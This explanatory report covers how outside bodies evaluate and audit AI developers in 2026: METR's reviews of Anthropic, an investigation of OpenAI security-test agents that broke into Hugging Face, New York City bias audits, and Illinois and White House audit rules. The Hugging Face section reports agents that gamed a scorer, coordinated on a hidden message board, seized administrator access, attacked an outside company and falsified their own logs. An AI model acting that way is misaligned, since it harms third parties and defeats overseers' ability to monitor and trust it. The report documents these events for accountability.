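METR had agreed to one more review before the October announcement, and that review appeared under the old terms five days after the announcement. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all their conclusions.

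| METR's work in 2026 | Main access | Company's power over the text | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information | Approve its own non-public information, or withdraw | Mostly unmentioned |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Test scores, questionnaire, interview and ten business days with the model | Review and edit | Not itemised |
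| Misalignment review, October | One internal report | Veto or redact | None |
| Research speed, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### How fast Anthropic's research is going

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether AI was already speeding up AI research before it could automate that research, a question METR had raised in May. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

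*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR got more than it had expected. METR had wide outside-the-box access, but it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore had no black-box access to the newest models whose progress it was measuring, and it depended on the scores Anthropic supplied for them.

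Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding applies to tasks with clear criteria for success. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

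The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Building such an index also requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which affects how much credit a model gets for solving a few more hard tasks. Other assumptions gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

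Inside access helped METR interpret the trend. METR learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. According to Brinsa, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. But Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

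METR also tried to work out how much of the increase AI caused. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If research was going at twice its old speed and the contributions add up, the other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old speed.

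Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

### What Anthropic removed

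METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative for those conclusions. The company said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe, because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

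Such a table lets readers see where METR's conclusions rest on evidence they can't examine. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report had to rely on METR to decide which gaps were worth mentioning. But a description of missing evidence doesn't let readers reinterpret it. That mattered a great deal in this case, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it all together.

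On the same day, METR published a companion piece on the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had the private version, where the central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speedup had passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

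The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could impose no consequence for this because Anthropic had set the threshold for itself.

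News coverage simplified the findings further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried a summary in which Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The summary left out that the estimate concerned well-specified tasks and was very uncertain.

### Who pays, and who may talk

METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that much money from donors, it does not depend financially on any one company's goodwill.

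Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and with Accenture, a large consulting firm that it pays. One client's fee matters less to a firm of Accenture's size than to a small evaluator.

Evaluators who take no fee still depend on companies to invite them back. METR can't study unreleased models or internal records without a company's permission, and this dependence led to the compromises in the Frontier Risk Report, even though no fee was involved. Donors who make up an evaluator's lost income can't restore access that a company has withdrawn.

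Secrecy also limits internal review at METR. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This lowers the risk of leaks, but fewer colleagues can look for mistakes in the work.

Evaluators also depend on the company's employees, who know which records exist and what the numbers mean. A dispute at OpenAI, where METR had investigated a security incident in summer 2026, raised the question of how freely employees can talk to an evaluator. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI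 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two accounts conflict, and the public cannot tell which is right. This matters to evaluators because employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. A contract that gives an evaluator access to staff should therefore also tell the staff what they may discuss and protect them when they do.

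### Is a redacted finding worth having?

METR released two reviews that autumn. Jurkovic and colleagues published everything they wanted to, but they had read only one internal report. The team that studied research speed spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff, though readers saw only part of the reasoning.

Shallow access would have revealed very little about research speed. Testing a public model can't show when Anthropic's employees started using a private one. Only someone who read both the public and private versions could notice that Anthropic had sounded more certain in public. A redacted account of facts like these is far better than none, and the redactions didn't stop METR from publishing the unwelcome conclusion that the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold.

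In the May review, by contrast, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because of its own tests of the model, and it could publish the results and methods of such tests. When a model's outputs are enough to answer a question, as they often are for questions about dangerous abilities, an open test is more useful to the public than a confidential one because other people can repeat it.

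Readers also need some way to judge the evaluator, as Cotra (2026) argued in September, while working at METR, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, few people can tell whether it investigated well, and a company could get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra also doubts that verifying companies' claims is what the field needs most, because their claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

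The November assessment fell well short of that standard. METR itself wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. McCandlish defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

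That defence, which METR recorded without endorsing, is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If the danger is that AI is progressing too fast, publishing evidence about why research has sped up could make it worse by helping competitors speed up too. Cotra wants companies to learn from one another's published evidence, but the lessons Cotra has in mind are about safety, such as how to train a model to behave well or monitor what it does. It is reasonable for Anthropic to treat the two kinds of evidence differently, but Anthropic also decides which passages fall into each group, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

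A second body that must keep the evidence confidential could check it, as judges do with trade secrets under protective orders, and say whether METR's conclusions follow from it and whether each redaction was necessary. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White acknowledged that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and described it as a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

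## The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face hack at OpenAI

At Anthropic, METR mostly reviewed arguments about what might go wrong, but in the summer of 2026 it went to OpenAI to investigate an actual incident. AI agents in an OpenAI security test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings on 26 August.

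### What happened, and who noticed

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The company ran tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat.

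In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by their written reasoning, most wanted information about the automated scorer so they could fool it. They expected it to check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had never set up that check.

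Hugging Face noticed first, and Scientific American reported that the company's own AI was integral to detecting the breach. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's technical report shows how many warnings the company had already had:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
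- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They rebuilt the service, and security tests resumed two days later.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
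- On 19 July, another alert prompted a wider investigation.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had collected some of the same credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack. It told Hugging Face, and went public the next day.

OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

### The questions OpenAI allowed

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether the agents had concealed their actions or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself, ExploitGym, had contributed. The test had contributed. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of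 the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope.

The investigation also did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the events of 19 July, when agents got deep into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not examine why staff had let the June run continue, how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

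The end date also weakened the answers to questions that were in scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, when agents probably had enough control of the underlying system to change or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the record, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

OpenAI answered some of the excluded questions itself. It reports that cheating and out-of-bounds probing increased during training, and that training sometimes rewarded them. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it, so the public has only the company's account of the causes and the remedy.

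Other researchers found evidence outside OpenAI's control. According to Fortune (2026), they found that agents had edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki almost 30 times from May to July. They also found more than 100 messages on public text-sharing sites, in which agents coordinated on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Public traces like these are incomplete, but researchers could examine them without OpenAI deciding which dates to include.

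### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 agent transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had selected these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know how complete the evidence was.

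They proposed a broader set of data on 3 August, but said they could go ahead without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead, since collecting everything would have taken much longer, and invited them back for two days to ask questions and continue the analysis.

On that second visit they checked how much was missing. They took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. Only three were in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a reliable estimate, but OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages and could trace only a quarter of them. It estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

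OpenAI invited them back again and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple text search for contact with the main message board. This set and the earlier one together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

The new evidence considerably changed the findings from the original two days. The investigators learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their own records, and they could now follow large projects from one agent to the next. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent that assigned work to many others, and not a stage of a project as they had thought.

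METR had no power to demand the extra transcripts, so it could only ask for them and, if OpenAI refused, tell readers what was missing. That was enough here, partly because OpenAI checked the complaint and accepted it.

### What a hundred messages can show

On the third visit, the investigators repeated the completeness test on the larger set. They randomly selected 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for where each was written. It found the exact action for 93 messages. It traced six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and did not find the author of the last one.

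Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts stopped early, and technical resets had wiped parts of others.

The sampling arithmetic for tests of a model's outputs also applies here. One author was missing out of 100, so the true share of messages by missing authors is at most about 4.7%, at 95% confidence. Seven actions were missing, so the unrecorded share is at most about 13%. The investigators' estimates are sensible, although a sample of this size doesn't quite support "well over 95%".

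The board held about 63,000 messages apart from files, so 4.7% would be nearly 3,000. An operation as large as the Hugging Face attack is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed among that many messages, but one agent doing something unusual, such as successfully erasing part of its record, could easily have been missed. The sample also came only from the main board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the same internal service. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents had exchanged some files and messages elsewhere, and the sample could not include messages that agents had deleted before OpenAI made its copy.

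### Weak points in the evidence

The investigators had extensive outside-the-box access to the incident. Among other things, they could read the agents' unedited reasoning and talk with nine OpenAI researchers. But they didn't even have black-box access to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after such an attack, but it meant nobody could rerun the model to see what it would do in a slightly different situation. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset.

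The transcripts didn't give times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated the times from clues in the text and asked OpenAI for 20 true times to check their estimates. Most estimates were accurate to within a few minutes, but some of the others could be wrong by hours.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators looked for subtler forgeries and found none, though a good enough forgery might leave no trace. The true share is probably higher than 7%, because their automated search missed several known cases.

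In a report published the same day, OpenAI said that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. But Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

The three investigators could not have read all the evidence in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and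 deceptively towards Hugging Face.

The investigators checked what they could by hand. They noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents but were not confident that they would have caught it. They ran twelve automated searches of the full set of transcripts but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of them. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Using another developer's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's system read its research records.

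Kahn (2026) argues in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that these errors also cast doubt on OpenAI's plan to have AI models monitor other models' reasoning. The concern is fair, but monitoring is in some ways easier than investigating. A monitor can raise an alarm when one agent writes that it has found a secret message board, without working out what 1,200 agents did over the following week.

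### What OpenAI could remove

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. Paraphrases are a poor substitute for quotations in judging what an agent intended. In several places, the investigators marked their own wording as uncertain. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained and used the research model.

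The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This is more informative than the terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report, under which most redactions went unmentioned. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

OpenAI commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They admitted knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and said this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive claims but didn't say which decisions were affected, so readers can't tell where the report might have been blunter about a company with less to offer METR in future.

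### The air-accident comparison

Kahn reports that critics objected to the investigation's six-day length, its narrow scope, the unavailable model and the missing logs. According to Kahn, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thinks the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a plane crash investigation in this way.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI developed the comparison in a *Guardian* article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general had shown interest. California later subpoenaed and sued OpenAI. But Arnold and Llerena wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and the company's conduct.

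Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a body to investigate serious AI incidents, modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. The board can issue subpoenas, talk to employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. To protect developers, Arnold and Llerena would allow an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, confine it to the incident, legally protect some confidential information and put one agency in charge.

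A body with these powers could have set its own dates at OpenAI, demanded the records of 19 July, and asked staff under oath why they let the June run continue. But even with subpoenas, a government agency would have had the same long transcripts to read and would have needed people who could interpret them. Arnold and Llerena therefore want it to work with organisations such as METR. The comparison with the transportation board is also limited when it comes to consequences, because the board makes recommendations and leaves penalties to others.

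METR had published its own proposal on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Finding the root cause would require much more access than OpenAI gave.

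| Access METR wants for a root-cause investigation | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, covering nearly all the main board's authors from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
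| Automated searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| For the deepest investigations, retraining with parts of the data removed | Outside the scope |

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and said a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

### The case for letting outsiders in early

The work at OpenAI was a narrower investigation of that kind. The report appeared 28 days after the agreement, which is less time than a company normally gets to answer a document request in a US federal lawsuit. The investigators received over a thousand transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, and could question OpenAI's researchers while those researchers were still working out what had happened. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did, or to let in outside researchers.

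The investigators could not impose consequences on OpenAI. OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym and halted all training and use of the research model before they arrived, and it decided for itself what to change afterwards. But without the inquiry, the public would have had only OpenAI's version of what the agents did. OpenAI also used the outside findings in its own analysis.

If a company that opens its records gets worse publicity than one that keeps them closed, other companies may not follow its example. METR considered this risk in its editorial decisions. A legal duty to admit investigators would address the risk more directly, because companies could no longer avoid scrutiny by not inviting them. Cotra, one of the three investigators, told Axios that the industry needs agreed rules "that are enforced uniformly and fairly".

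## Audits required by law or pledge: New York City, Illinois and the White House Accord

METR needed an invitation from Anthropic and OpenAI, but some audits are required by law. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to hire an independent auditor to test each tool for bias every year. Employers must also post the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

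### What a bias audit measures

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as the rate at which a tool selects people from one race or gender category, divided by the rate for the category it selects most often. Suppose a tool puts forward 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is

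0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can be a poor guide to who gets a job. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, equal shares of two groups could score above the median while very unequal shares get interviews.

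US regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. The women's ratio in the example is below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law, although federal discrimination law would still apply.

The ratio also does not account for the number of applicants. If the tool in the example treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With ten times as many applicants, the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap only about once in 100,000 times.

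The audit covers race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability. It doesn't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a tool that chose applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios from tiny samples are erratic. *Null Compliance* found that a fifth of the ratios in the reports it collected were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

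The employer supplies data on its own applicants, sometimes pooled with data from other employers that use the same product. Most employers lease their tools from software vendors, and the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. Employers and their auditors typically have no direct access to the vendor's system or training data. An auditor can therefore calculate every ratio correctly without knowing how the tool works or whether the records are complete. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, include data requirements and data reliability among the problems they met while building software for these audits.

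### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 for audit reports and notices to applicants. They searched as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and had Consumer Reports write to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

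The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, meaning that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two employers lease the same tool but only one gives its score more weight than any other factor, only that employer needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it falls within the definition, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision.

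An employer without a published report might not use such a tool, might consider itself exempt, might have put the report somewhere obscure, or might be breaking the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company wrote that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York in order to comply.

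Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, broke the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the average report contained about 30 ratios and a tool breaks the rule if even one is low. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down a report showing low ratios for two groups, but they couldn't find out why.

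Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a low ratio on a public website is evidence for anyone who wants to bring a discrimination case. The penalty for posting nothing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers put at a maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and the employer pays the penalty only if the city notices the violation.

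The city often missed violations because the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints from people who usually couldn't know that a tool had screened them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's own checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one.

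The 17 cases are only potential violations, because the Comptroller's staff also had difficulty establishing which employers the law covers. That difficulty affects both counts, so it can't easily explain why they differ so much. In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

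Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. The most useful change to Local Law 144 would be to require every employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and how much weight it gives them, so that inspectors could start from a list.

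### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (known as SB 315), on 6 July 2026.

The Act defines its scope with numbers, which leaves companies much less room to dispute whether they are covered than New York City's definition does. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

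Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the use of unreleased models inside the company. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and met the Act's other disclosure duties.

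Because the company writes its own framework, an auditor can report that the company skipped a promised test but need not judge whether the promised tests were good enough. A developer that promises little also has fewer commitments it could violate. Companies must publish their frameworks, which limits this problem somewhat because readers can compare their promises. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

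**Access.** The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself, and it gives no express right to interview staff. That could be a serious gap. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people. Handing an auditor a million documents is as useless as handing over none, Chiodo says in an article by Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

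The Act also protects certain safety staff who report dangers or violations to specified recipients, including the Attorney General, a state emergency agency, federal authorities and their own managers, but not the auditor. After the dispute at OpenAI over contact with METR, an employee might reasonably want that protection in writing before talking to an auditor.

**Independence.** The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules wouldn't prevent an auditor from softening a report in the hope of being hired again next year. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit.

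Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the auditor needs experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models. But Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. At least at first, auditors will have to borrow from accounting and cybersecurity and work out the rest themselves.

**Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The company initially decides what counts as a trade secret.

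The state also receives a redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters expected officials to hold some. But it gives officials no clear right to demand one. The Attorney General could seek the unredacted report through discovery after suing the company.

**Penalties.** A developer that fails to have an audit done, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The sum is trivial for the leading companies, which may worry more about the publicity.

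### Disclosure in California and New York

California and New York have no equivalent of the Illinois audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. California's SB 53 instead requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes the same approach from 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

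Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as versions of a common template, with similar definitions and thresholds. A developer can therefore reuse much of the paperwork it prepared for one state in the others. Of the three, only Illinois requires someone outside the company to compare those documents with its records every year. In California and New York, a false statement in a framework may go unnoticed until an employee speaks out, an incident occurs or an official investigates.

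Other state laws deal with the auditors themselves. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for outside verification, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. California could therefore end up registering auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Illinois does require developers to hire auditors, but it has no register of them.

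### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They promised to monitor the risks of their models, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the results. The Accord gave no dates. In December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

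| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the safeguards |
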